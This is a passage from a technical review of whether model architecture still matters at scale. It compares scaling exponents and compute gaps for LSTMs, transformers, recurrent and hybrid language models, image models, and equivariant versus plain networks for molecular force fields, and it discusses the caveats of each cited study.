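- a modern plain transformer, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters;
- a "retro" transformer, with four changes from after 2017 undone (activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule);
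- a one-layer LSTM, with between 1.6 million and 20.5 million parameters.

For each architecture, they tuned the learning rate at 11 sizes. They then subtracted an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The exponents imply that this gap grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute, so the gap nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in *C*. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2017 models and got a gap of about 77 times, close to an earlier estimate of 60.

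Among transformers, by contrast, undoing all four later changes increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Multiplying their separately measured gains predicts 3.55, so the gains overlap. The scaling exponent barely changed, which means the improvements reduce compute by a constant factor.

Whether architecture matters more with scale therefore depends on which two architectures are compared. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. A series of these models trained with increasing compute would appear to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but would show only a constant factor of 2 when measured against a dense transformer.

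### What could be wrong with the LSTM result

The models are tiny. With the floor added back, the two thresholds are losses of 5.3 and 4.4, or perplexities of about 200 and 80. A model with a perplexity of 200 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. Models this weak have no practical use, and their exponents may not hold for strong ones.

The LSTM may also be weaker than necessary. It has one layer at every size and grows only in width, while the transformers grow in both depth and width. Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs were worse at every size they tried and had a lower exponent. But they tested only up to about 20 million parameters, which is little evidence about the best depth at a billion. Training also propagated errors back through at most 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the transformer could use the whole 128-token sequence.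 Gundlach and colleagues concede that finding good scaling recipes for transformers took the field years, and that similar effort might improve the LSTM's scaling.

The assumed floor of 1.9 is a smaller problem. When the researchers fitted the floor freely, it came out close to 1.9 for all three architectures. Moving it between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the exponents little, partly because the measured losses are far above it.

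The extrapolation is the weakest part. The fits start at 10^16 FLOPs, but the headline estimates are for 1.3 × 10^22, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in a total gain of 3,360. If the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues cite some outside support for the direction of the trend, an earlier study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, although other studies found little change in exponents across architectures.

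### Recurrent models after the LSTM

Stronger recurrent models than the 2017 LSTM now exist. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that stores its memory as a matrix, processes a sequence in parallel chunks, and alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers. In effect, it keeps the transformer's layout and replaces only attention.

The sweep is far larger than the LSTM sweep. It includes 672 training runs, with models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The baseline is a plain decoder-only transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. Both architectures trained on the same web text in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

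xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. The exponents were nearly the same, between 0.046 and 0.047 for xLSTM and between 0.047 and 0.050 for the transformer. They are about half the size of Gundlach and colleagues' exponents mainly because Beck and colleagues did not subtract a floor in these fits, so the two sets are not comparable.

The transformer's exponent is slightly higher than xLSTM's at every data-to-parameter ratio for which both are published. Taken literally, this implies that the transformer's loss would eventually fall below xLSTM's. If xLSTM's loss were 2% lower and its exponent 0.002 smaller, the transformer would catch up after compute had grown about 20,000-fold. The published exponents have only three decimal places, so this estimate is unreliable.

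A small study of image-and-text models may already show a difference in scaling exponents. Gerami, Madani and Duraiswami (2026), in *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers*, replaced ordinary attention with linear attention in vision transformers of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. They concluded that both kinds follow similar scaling laws, with parameter-count exponents of 0.362 for ordinary attention and 0.332 for linear. But their fitted curves put the linear model's loss 5% higher at the smallest size and 14% higher at the largest. Three sizes, each trained with a different batch size, are too few to tell whether the gap really widens with scale.

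xLSTM wins because its recurrent layers need fewer operations than attention, so it can have more parameters for the same compute budget. Beck and colleagues found that when they plotted loss against number of parameters, the best models of both kinds at each budget lay close to a single line, so a parameter is worth about the same in either architecture. On this reading, xLSTM's built-in structure provides no useful information about language and only reduces the computation per parameter.

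xLSTM's advantage depends on the context length. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, and at 8,192 tokens it is a substantial share of the total. Beck and colleagues repeated part of the sweep with 2,048 and 16,384 tokens and found that xLSTM was still ahead, with a larger lead at longer contexts. They measured training compute in FLOPs, not hours on a chip.

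The training recipe may also favour xLSTM, since they derived it from the one used for their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM model. They measured only loss and left downstream and long-context tasks, where a fixed-size state is most likely to hurt performance, for future work.

### A constant factor of about two

Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, did test downstream tasks. They trained a decoder-only transformer based on Llama 3.2, a pure Mamba-2 model (a later version of the state-space model Mamba), and hybrids of the two. The sweep covers four sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters and five budgets. The table gives the best loss at each budget across the four sizes. The hybrid in the table alternates whole attention layers with whole Mamba layers.

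| Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Mamba | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^19 | 3.155 | 3.050 | 3.037 |
| 4 × 10^19 | 3.066 | 2.983 | 2.972 |
| 8 × 10^19 | 2.960 | 2.885 | 2.869 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 2.833 | 2.772 | 2.769 |
| 4 × 10^20 | 2.760 | 2.691 | 2.672 |

Mamba's lead over the transformer in loss shrinks from 0.105 to about 0.07, but its advantage in compute remains a roughly constant factor, as in version (c). By interpolation between the transformer's results, the transformer needs about 2.2 times Mamba's compute to match Mamba's loss at the lowest budget, and 1.7 or 1.8 times at the next three.

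The evidence for the factor's size is weaker than the evidence that it stays constant. In the same paper's main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Mamba trained with 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs had a loss of 2.736, only 0.014 lower than the transformer's. In the sweep, a Mamba of the same size reached a lower loss, 2.712, with less compute and data. Something other than the architecture, perhaps the learning-rate schedule, changed Mamba's loss by more than its 0.014 lead over the transformer.

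The loss also doesn't reflect Mamba's weaker results on some tasks. After Bae and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter models to summarise government reports, Mamba scored 13.1 and the transformer 20.6. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the scores were 36.5 and 51.9. Two layers with some ordinary attention, out of 13, were enough to keep the hybrids within about a point of the transformer on both tasks, and the hybrids still had the better loss.

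*Every Attention Matters* (2025), the technical report on the Ring-linear models, reports similar results for hybrids. Its fitted curves of loss against FLOPs show that hybrids of linear and ordinary attention consistently beat ordinary attention alone. A hybrid with seven linear-attention layers for each ordinary one did well at high FLOP budgets.

The largest controlled comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), by Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with their existing Olmo 3 model. The hybrid has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for each layer of ordinary attention.

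The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as the transformer with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. The two models used about the same compute per token, so the hybrid saved compute in about the same proportions. In fully controlled experiments at smaller scale, hybrids also made better use of each training token than transformers did.

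This comparison also calls for some caution because Olmo 3 is not quite a plain transformer. Three quarters of its attention layers look back only over a limited window, and the hybrid replaced exactly those layers. Merrill and colleagues also made a few small changes to the training configuration. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code, scoring 17.1 against Olmo 3's 19.6. After further training on selected data, it led in all the main areas they tested.

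### A sweep in which the gaps close

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to version (a). It compares a decoder-only transformer that uses ordinary attention throughout with six hybrids, each of which alternates ordinary attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. Three hybrids use sliding windows, in which a token attends only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and the other three use recurrent layers. The main models had 15 million to 104 million parameters, excluding the table of token vectors, and the researchers trained each on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

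On ordinary text, the loss curves of all seven models nearly coincided. On a measure of how well a model uses distant context, the gaps were large after little training and then shrank, until the hybrids roughly matched the transformer. The hybrid with the widest window was the slowest to catch up, which Qiao and colleagues call "Large-Window Laziness". A wide window already supplies most of the context needed to predict the next token, so training puts little pressure on the ordinary attention layers to look further back.

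One experiment tested which layers use distant context by blocking each kind's access to anything more than about 2,048 tokens away. Restricting the ordinary attention layers made long-context prediction much worse in every hybrid. Restricting the layers that need less computation hardly mattered, even for recurrent layers, which can in principle carry information from any distance. This suggests that the hybrids converge because they all contain the same ordinary attention layers. The result therefore does not extend to a model with no attention, and Mamba's summarisation scores seem to indicate that it would not hold there.

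The overlapping loss curves conflict with the other sweeps less than they appear to. Qiao and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of tokens, which ignores the savings in FLOPs. Loss also falls so slowly with more data that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in data. In Bae and colleagues' main experiment, at 60 billion tokens each, the hybrids' losses were only 0.015 and 0.022 lower than the transformer's. Doubling the transformer's data from 27 to 54 billion tokens lowered its loss by 0.073, so an advantage of 0.022 is equivalent to roughly 20% more data. On a chart, such curves would nearly touch. Finally, the convergence is partly a prediction, because at the largest size, 477 million parameters, Qiao and colleagues trained only the plain transformer and the 128-token-window hybrid, and drew the other curves from fits to smaller models.

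### Plain models scale well, and the choice still costs more at scale

In these sweeps, the plain decoder-only transformer has a scaling exponent as good as any rival's, or very nearly, and clearly better than the LSTM's. This supports the claim that it is competitive at scale, but not the claim that architecture stops mattering, because the gap to the LSTM widens with compute and the gap to the best recent hybrids stays at a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 wherever researchers have measured it in compute.

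A fixed efficiency advantage saves more tokens as training runs get longer, and on the Olmo run a factor of two amounted to nearly 3 trillion tokens. The recent hybrids are also a reason not to generalise the 2022 results to all linear attention. Performer scaled worse than the plain model in an encoder-decoder where it replaced ordinary attention, but newer recurrent layers, combined with a few ordinary attention layers, scale as well as the plain model and start ahead of it.

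## Images and molecules: tasks whose structure is known in advance

Unlike designers of the recurrent and hybrid language models, designers of image and molecule models know facts about the task that they can build into the architecture. A cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph, and rotating a molecule does not change its energy. The second fact is an exact law of physics, and a network can be designed to obey it exactly.

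These tasks are therefore where built-in structure is most likely to help. If a plain transformer catches up here, that is strong evidence that architecture stops mattering at scale, but if it falls behind, we learn less about text, where nobody has an equally exact law to build in.

None of the transformers below is decoder-only at prediction time. Image patches and the atoms in a molecule have no natural reading order, so each patch or atom can attend to all the others, as in an encoder-only model. One of the molecular transformers was pretrained with a causal mask, so it is the closest to a GPT-style model.

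### Images: a lead that better convolutional networks erased

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts a photograph into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and feeds them to an encoder-only transformer as if they were words. Trained only on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million images from a private Google collection, the largest version scored 88.55% on ImageNet. A large convolutional network pretrained on the same collection scored 87.54% and took about four times as much hardware time to train. Adding a convolutional front end to the transformer helped small models but made no difference to the largest ones.

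That looked like a crossover, version (b) of the claim. Three years later, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks with a comparable budget. They used a newer family called NFNets, about 4 billion labelled images, and between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss on held-out images followed a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and the best network scored 90.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. A Vision Transformer with nearly 2 billion parameters, pretrained by Google on about 3 billion images, had scored 90.45%.

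The transformers' lead in 2020 therefore owed at least as much to the convolutional networks and training recipes of the time as to convolution itself. The tie is also weak evidence that the two designs are equal, because Smith and colleagues compared their results with published transformer scores and did not retrain the transformers. Many of the remaining ImageNet errors come from ambiguous or wrong labels, so scores around 90% are close to a ceiling, and a twofold difference in compute could easily have no visible effect on them.

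The largest image models are now transformers, and convolution is used mainly in smaller ones. In 2025, Meta trained DINOv3, a Vision Transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and then trained small convolutional networks to imitate it.

A more recent experiment keeps the transformer's computation and constrains only its weights. *Platonic Transformers* (Islam, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides the attention heads into groups that process the input in different orientations, and makes the groups share weights. With only one orientation, the model is an ordinary Vision Transformer. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version had 85.1 million parameters and scored 91.65%. A version that shares weights across the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle had 14.2 million parameters and scored 92.78%, with the same amount of computation.

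The difference is about four times the reported spread of either score. It is also a little surprising, because photographs have a right way up. Islam and colleagues suggest that edges and parts of objects still appear at many angles, so detectors for them are worth reusing at different angles. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers generally expect built-in structure to help when there is so little data.

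### Colliding objects: about half the error at every budget

A fair test of the effect of built-in symmetry needs two networks that differ in little else. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) came close to this by comparing two transformers on predicting how solid objects move as they fall and collide. Each model receives the surfaces of 3 to 10 simulated objects at two moments, as thousands of small triangles, and predicts where every corner will be one time step later. Rotating the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer in the same way.

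The equivariant model was GATr, a transformer whose tokens include groups of 16 numbers that represent points, directions and rotations. Its layers use only operations whose outputs rotate, shift or reflect along with their inputs. The baseline was a standard transformer without position encodings, but it shared two specialised features with GATr. In both models, half of the attention heads could attend only to triangles from the same object, and the output stage moved each object as one rigid piece. Brehmer and colleagues added the rigid output because it improved performance substantially.

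They varied the training budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs and fitted these curves for the best loss at each budget *C*:

- plain transformer: 1.03 × C^(−0.268)
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 × C^(−0.236)

The plain model's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant model's at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 times at the largest. By the same curves, the plain model needs about 21 times the equivariant model's compute to match its loss at the smallest budget, and about 9 times at the largest.

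Taken literally, the fits predict a crossover near 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the training compute of the largest language models when the study appeared. But the 95% intervals for the exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 for the plain model and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one), so the data fit a constant gap just as well, which would be version (c) with a constant large enough to matter.

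FLOP counts overstate the equivariant model's advantage, though, because its many small operations use GPUs inefficiently. Brehmer and colleagues report that training times for two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ by up to a factor of ten. On current hardware, that could cancel most of a 9-fold or 21-fold advantage.

#### Augmentation replaces data but not compute

The simplest substitute for built-in symmetry is data augmentation, which randomly rotates, shifts or reflects each training example every time the model sees it. Brehmer and colleagues tested this by fixing training compute at 10^18 FLOPs and varying the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. With little data, the equivariant model far outperformed the plain one, but augmentation closed the gap when the plain model went through the data thousands of times.

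When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. This is expected, because rotating an example the model has never seen only produces another new example. Augmentation can help when the dataset is small, but not when data is plentiful and compute is the limit.

### Force fields: exponents that rise with symmetry

A machine-learned force field is a network that takes the element and position of every atom in a molecule and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Chemists use it in place of density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation that is accurate but slow. Rotating the molecule should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces in the same way.

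Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules from OMol25, a large public dataset, in a single pass. All four are message-passing networks, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from atoms within a fixed distance. They all have locality built in and differ mainly in how they represent direction:

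- The unconstrained network uses the raw differences between atomic positions and has to learn about rotation from examples.
- EGNN also carries vectors that rotate with the molecule.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change, and considers four atoms at a time.
- eSEN carries higher-order features, which describe an atom's surroundings in finer directional detail than a vector can.

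The table gives the exponents that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted to the best loss at each compute budget. The last column follows from the exponent.

| Network | Scaling exponent in compute | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.403 | about 6 times |

According to these fits, the unconstrained network's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10^15 FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10^17. The gap widens with scale, which is version (d) of the claim. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU-hours, which take into account the inefficiency of equivariant layers. Raising the highest order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also raised its exponent, and the difference between eSEN and the unconstrained network persisted on a more varied sample of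 4 million molecules.

There is good evidence that something in these architectures changes the exponent, but weaker evidence that symmetry is the cause. According to sample complexity theory, building in rotational symmetry should hardly change the exponent for a molecule with dozens of atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out this mismatch between theory and results, and conclude that symmetry does more than reduce the dimension of the problem.

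The ranking may also partly reflect other differences. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN despite its lower-order features, perhaps because it processes four atoms together. It also used a wider neighbourhood, 10 ångströms (Å) instead of 6, because the smaller one sometimes failed. The unconstrained network got worse with depth in a test at 1 million parameters, so the researchers kept it at 5 layers and made it wider, up to 79 million parameters. eSEN had 12 layers and at most 3.7 million parameters. A better unconstrained design might have scaled better.

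#### Teaching rotation to an unconstrained network

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried three ways to give the unconstrained network the missing symmetry without changing its architecture.

One experiment tested augmentation by training on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the network eventually overfitted and its power law broke down. Augmentation restored the exponent to about 0.14, the same as for fresh data, but the gap to eSEN kept growing.

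They also added a symmetry loss, which trains the network on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule alongside the original. The exponent in compute stayed the same, but the network needed more compute to reach a given loss because each step took six times as much.

Averaging the trained network's predictions over many rotations of the input, without changing its training, makes the output almost perfectly symmetric. But it reduced the error only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rotations.

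Averaging removed the unconstrained network's dependence on a molecule's orientation but did not help much, so most of its error must come from something else. The equivariant networks probably do better because their features describe geometry more efficiently, and they obey the symmetry as a by-product.

### A billion plain parameters against six million

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) removed even the locality of message passing, so any atom could attend to any other. They took the layers of Meta's Llama 2 language model, dropped the position encodings, and gave the model each atom's element and raw coordinates.

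In pretraining, the model read each molecule as a sequence of elements, positions, energy and forces, with the numerical values rounded into bins, and predicted the next token under a causal mask. It made 10 passes through 4 million OMol25 molecules. For fine-tuning, the researchers removed the causal mask, replaced the output layer with one that predicts energies and forces directly, and trained the model for up to 60 more passes. They rotated the molecules randomly in both stages.

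One study compared a model of about 1 billion parameters with a small eSEN trained with roughly the same number of FLOPs, testing both on molecular compositions absent from the training data.

| | Plain transformer | Small eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 8.5 × 10^19 | about 10^20 |
| Energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
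| Time to process 100 atoms | 17.2 ms | 26.3 ms |

The transformer's energy error is 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41% higher. Forces matter more in many uses because a simulation uses them to move the atoms at each step. The transformer was faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters, because eSEN reuses its parameters for every pair of neighbouring atoms and current chips run dense matrix operations very efficiently.

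The transformer also learned much of the structure that its designers had left out. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell off roughly with the square of their distance and became weak at around 6 to 12 Å, about where message-passing networks have their cutoffs. The forces it predicted for rotated molecules pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99.

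However, a model can be nearly symmetric and still be inaccurate, and this one made larger force errors than eSEN.

### Why the two force-field studies seem to disagree

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the penalty for leaving out symmetry grows with scale, while Kreiman and colleagues found that a network without built-in symmetry is competitive. Both results can be right because the studies tested different networks and asked different questions.

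The unconstrained model with the exponent of 0.142 is a message-passing network, so that exponent does not describe a plain transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a transformer that took raw coordinates, but its loss levelled off almost at once and stayed flat for the rest of training. They attributed this to removing locality as well as symmetry.

Kreiman and colleagues trained a very similar architecture successfully, so the recipe must have made the difference. Their pretraining stage may have helped, and so may giving the model exact coordinates as well as binned ones. On a smaller dataset, the exact coordinates reduced the force error after pretraining from about 60 to 40 meV/Å. Training a transformer without built-in physics still took a good deal of engineering, including batches of more than 1,024 molecules, careful limits on the size of each update, and restarting unstable runs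 with a lower learning rate.

Kreiman and colleagues compared their transformer with eSEN at only one compute budget. They showed that the transformer improves predictably with size, and that curves fitted to models of 5 to 90 million parameters predict the loss of one with 306 million. But they fitted no such curve for eSEN, so their results cannot show whether the gap in force error would shrink or grow with more compute.

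The tie also depends on how well the small eSEN was trained. When Islam and colleagues trained it themselves for 80 passes through the same 4 million molecules, its energy error was 107.8 meV, compared with 118.0 meV for the plain transformer. If both errors were measured on the same validation molecules, the transformer loses its lead on energy error, the only accuracy measure on which it was ahead.

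### Learned symmetry and partial symmetry

Some approaches fall between a fully equivariant network and a plain one. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes TransIP, an encoder-only transformer trained with an extra loss. When a molecule is rotated, a small helper network predicts how the transformer's internal representation should change. The loss penalises the difference between that prediction and the actual representation.

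After five passes through 4 million molecules, the largest TransIP model, with 302 million parameters, had a force error of 58 meV/Å, compared with 485 for the same transformer trained with augmentation alone. This is not good evidence against augmentation, because the augmented models' error rose from 180 at 14 million parameters to 485 at 302 million, which suggests that training had failed. Kreiman and colleagues reached 18.4 with augmentation, a billion parameters and far longer training.

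After 80 passes, TransIP's force errors were 31.9, 20.4 and 14.7 at 14, 85 and 302 million parameters, which implies an exponent of about 0.25 in the number of parameters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured 0.28 for their unconstrained network and 0.82 for eSEN. The comparison is rough because the losses and training lengths differ, but it fits their finding that a symmetry loss does not make a network scale like an equivariant one. The 80-pass versions were also not fully plain, because Elhag and colleagues gave them the distances between atoms, which rotation does not change.

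The Platonic Transformer instead builds part of the symmetry into its architecture. In three dimensions, it can share weights across the 12 rotations that map a tetrahedron onto itself, or the 24 that do so for an octahedron. It is exactly equivariant to these rotations and has to learn all the others. Because its computation is the same as an ordinary transformer's, it avoids the operations that slow down equivariant networks. In Islam and colleagues' tests, the tetrahedral version processed 2.6 times as many atoms per second during training as the small eSEN.

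The table compares force errors on OMol25. Training budgets differ, so it gives only a rough order.

| Model | How it handles rotation | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, 1 billion parameters (Kreiman and colleagues) | random rotations in training | 18.4 |
| TransIP, 302 million (Elhag and colleagues) | extra loss, plus distances as input | 14.7 |
| Small eSEN, 6 million | built in | 13.0 (12.6 when Islam and colleagues retrained it) |
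| Platonic Transformer, 60 million (Islam and colleagues) | 12 rotations built in | 9.3 |
| GemNet-OC | built in | 9.0 |
| Medium eSEN | built in | 6.8 |

The medium eSEN has half the error of the small one, a larger gap than any between the small eSEN and the transformers. So whether a transformer is "competitive with equivariant networks" can depend on the size of the equivariant network.

The Platonic Transformer has the best result of the transformers here, but the main OMol25 comparison does not include the same model without shared weights, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from symmetry and how much from the training recipe. Islam and colleagues ran that control on a smaller task, predicting a protein's motion. Sharing weights across 12 rotations reduced the error from 2.11 to 1.80 when they modelled only the protein's backbone, and from 2.60 to 2.36 when they modelled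 every atom. Because this comparison used one model size, we can't tell whether the gain is the constant factor that theory predicts for a finite set of rotations.

### When built-in symmetry gets in the way

Besides slowing a network down, exact symmetry limits the directional detail it can represent in practice. An equivariant network sorts its features by angular order, and higher orders describe finer directional detail. The computation needed to combine features grows steeply with the highest order, as the sixth power in the simplest implementation, so designers rarely go above order 4. Energies and forces need only low orders, but some other quantities, such as the interactions between electrons in a metal, need order 6.

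*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this cutoff by fitting models to such a quantity in a single structure of 64 gold atoms and evaluating them on 99 others. MACE, an equivariant network, predicted the orders up to its cutoff well. It could build some higher orders by multiplying lower ones, but its predictions of these on new structures were often no better than always predicting zero. It could not fit orders beyond those, even on the training structure.

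Their own model, PET, has no such cutoff in angular order. It uses attention among the neighbours of each atom and learns rotation from randomly rotated examples. With about as many parameters as MACE, PET handled every order, except that one small version failed on the highest order until the researchers changed its output layers. A full-order MACE of the same size also worked, but the smallest PET ran 1.7 times faster.

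Building the correct structure into a network can also limit it. The symmetry is exact, but an equivariant network also needs a cutoff to keep computation manageable, and the cutoff rules out some correct answers. More data cannot fix this, just as it could not fix the rigid seasonal model of electricity demand.

PET also became more symmetric as it grew. Abbott and colleagues trained versions with 2.8 to 64.9 million parameters on several properties of molecules, and in nearly every case the larger models had lower error and depended less on orientation. For the finest angular detail of the electron density, the dependence fell three- to fourfold but still accounted for at least half of the remaining error, because the total error had shrunk almost as fast. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models reduced the dependence further, in proportion to one over the square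 root of their number, but each added model required more computation.

Whether the leftover asymmetry matters depends on how a chemist uses the predictions. Abbott and colleagues computed infrared and Raman spectra, which show how a molecule absorbs and scatters light, for 7,184 molecules. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match with the reference spectrum, PET averaged 0.994 to 0.997, depending on its size, and an equivariant MACE model averaged 0.996.

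The worst case was tetrafluoroaniline, whose Raman spectrum scored from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation. Averaging over all orientations brought the spectrum no closer to the reference. The researchers concluded that asymmetry is likely a symptom of chemistry that is rare in the training data, not the cause of the errors. This agrees with what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw when they averaged predictions over rotations for a different kind of network and task.

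### Does the benefit shrink or grow with scale?

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh most directly in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (machine-learned interatomic potentials, another name for force fields). They trained AllScAIP, an attention-based model, on up to about 100 million examples and changed its components at different scales to measure their value. Physics-based inductive biases helped the model use data more efficiently when the model and dataset were small, but the benefit shrank as both grew and in some cases became a disadvantage. AllScAIP had the lowest energy and force errors on OMol25 when it appeared.

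This is version (b) for those biases. But attention connecting every atom to every other stayed essential at every scale. Without it, the model missed long-range forces. This attention is also an architectural choice, although a general one, so even the study most favourable to removing built-in physics does not support the idea that architecture stops mattering. AllScAIP also conserves energy, which plain transformers don't do unless trained to.

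Several differences could explain why Qu and colleagues saw the benefit shrink while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw it grow. Qu and colleagues used about three times as many training examples and changed parts of one attention-based model. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared separate message-passing designs, each small enough to train on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. An attention-based network may learn geometry better than the simple unconstrained network that scaled poorly. If so, the exponent of 0.142 is due more to a weak baseline than to the lack of symmetry constraints.

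Of these experiments, only the rigid-body one compared a plain transformer with an equivariant one of similar design across a thousandfold range of compute, and the gap in loss stayed near a factor of two. But its largest run used 10^19 FLOPs, about a tenth of what Kreiman and colleagues used for their billion-parameter model. None of these studies fitted scaling exponents for a well-trained plain transformer and an equivariant network on the same molecules, so whether the gap in force error closes with scale is still unknown.

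## Language-model designs compared at a fixed size

Comparing architectures at many sizes takes a lot of compute. Beck and colleagues, for example, needed 672 training runs to compare two. An experiment that needs less fixes the model's size, the data and the training recipe, changes one part of the design and measures the result. If the result changes by more than the noise floor, that part is responsible. The cause is hard to identify when two architectures differ in many ways.

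A comparison at one size cannot give a scaling exponent, so it does not show whether a lead will last in larger models. Most of these experiments also make only small changes to a transformer, so they show how much a developer can gain by adjusting the plain design, but not how that design compares with something as different as an LSTM.

### More than 40 modifications at 223 million parameters

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of the changes in one codebase (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Their baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer with 12 layers in each stack and 223 million parameters. They trained every variant on C4 to fill in missing stretches of text, then fine-tuned it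 on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each one from scratch to translate English into German. With few exceptions, the variants shared hyperparameters and roughly matched the baseline in either parameters or operations.

Most of the changes did not help. The table shows a selection.

| Variant | Final loss | SuperGLUE score | Training steps per second |
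|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.7 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU (gated feed-forward layers) | 1.789 | 76.0 | 3.53 |
| RMS normalisation (a simpler rescaling of vectors) | 1.821 | 75.5 | 3.68 |
| Switch (mixture of experts) | 1.758 | 75.4 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.8 | 2.24 |
| Transparent attention (extra links between encoder layers) | 1.874 | 54.3 | 3.33 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.989 | 63.1 | 4.07 |
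| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 0.88 |

Most of the changes that helped were small, such as a new activation function, or added parameters or slowed training. The rest, and some of those that added parameters, came from researchers working in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. A design's success may therefore depend partly on the code and settings its inventors used to develop it.

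Developers did adopt some of the small changes. Llama-style models use both SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, so today's "plain" transformer is better than the 2017 version partly because of architecture research.

Narang and colleagues also measured how much the loss varies between runs, by running each variant five times for the first eighth of training. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. SwiGLU's loss was 0.055 lower, a difference of 11 standard deviations. They did not measure this variation for the fine-tuned scores. One variant, which replaced the baseline's activation function with a similar one called GeLU, ended with the same loss as the baseline but scored 4 points higher on SuperGLUE, so gaps of a few points on that test may be noise.

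### Nineteen newer modifications at 1.2 and 3 billion

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise on decoder-only models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared a plain Llama-style transformer with 1.2 billion parameters against 19 modifications, most of them from after 2020. All 20 configurations trained on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same optimiser settings, and used almost exactly the same number of operations per step.

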